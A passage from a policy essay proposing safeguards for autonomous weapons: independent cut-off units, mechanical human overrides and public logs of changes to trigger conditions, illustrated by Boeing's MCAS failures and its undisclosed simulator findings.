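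Putting the cut-off in a separate unit does not stop a software update from widening the conditions that trigger it. A separate unit would also add weight and cost, especially if it needed its own camera. Sharing the missile's camera would be cheaper, but then a single fault could cause errors in both the targeting software and the check on it, much as one faulty sensor was enough to make MCAS activate wrongly.

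People also need a separate way to stop the machine. The tanker's pilots could cut off MCAS with the movement they would make anyway if the nose dropped, while crews on the 737 MAX had to diagnose the fault amid several other alarms. A soldier with a locked rifle would be in a similar position and could use a simple mechanical release more easily than a menu, though a murderer could use the release too.

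### Public logs

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but continued to assume that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA wrote, approved or received these documents. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

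A log therefore protects people only if someone outside the organisation reads it. The public version of a cut-off's log could list each change to what triggers the cut-off, what it does, whether the user can reverse it and who controls it, with the date and the reason. An army could also publish how many times its missiles aborted and how many times they did so by mistake. It would not have to release the images or the software, which an enemy could use to fool the weapon.

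Armies would object that an enemy could learn what to imitate even from a list of protected objects. This objection is weak for emblems, which treaties already publish, but stronger for subtler entries, such as the movements that the software classifies as surrender. An independent inspector with security clearance could check those entries and publish only the number of changes. Bode and Watts had to piece together the history of air defences from press releases, news reports and marketing material. With even a basic public log, they could have counted how often each system's powers grew.
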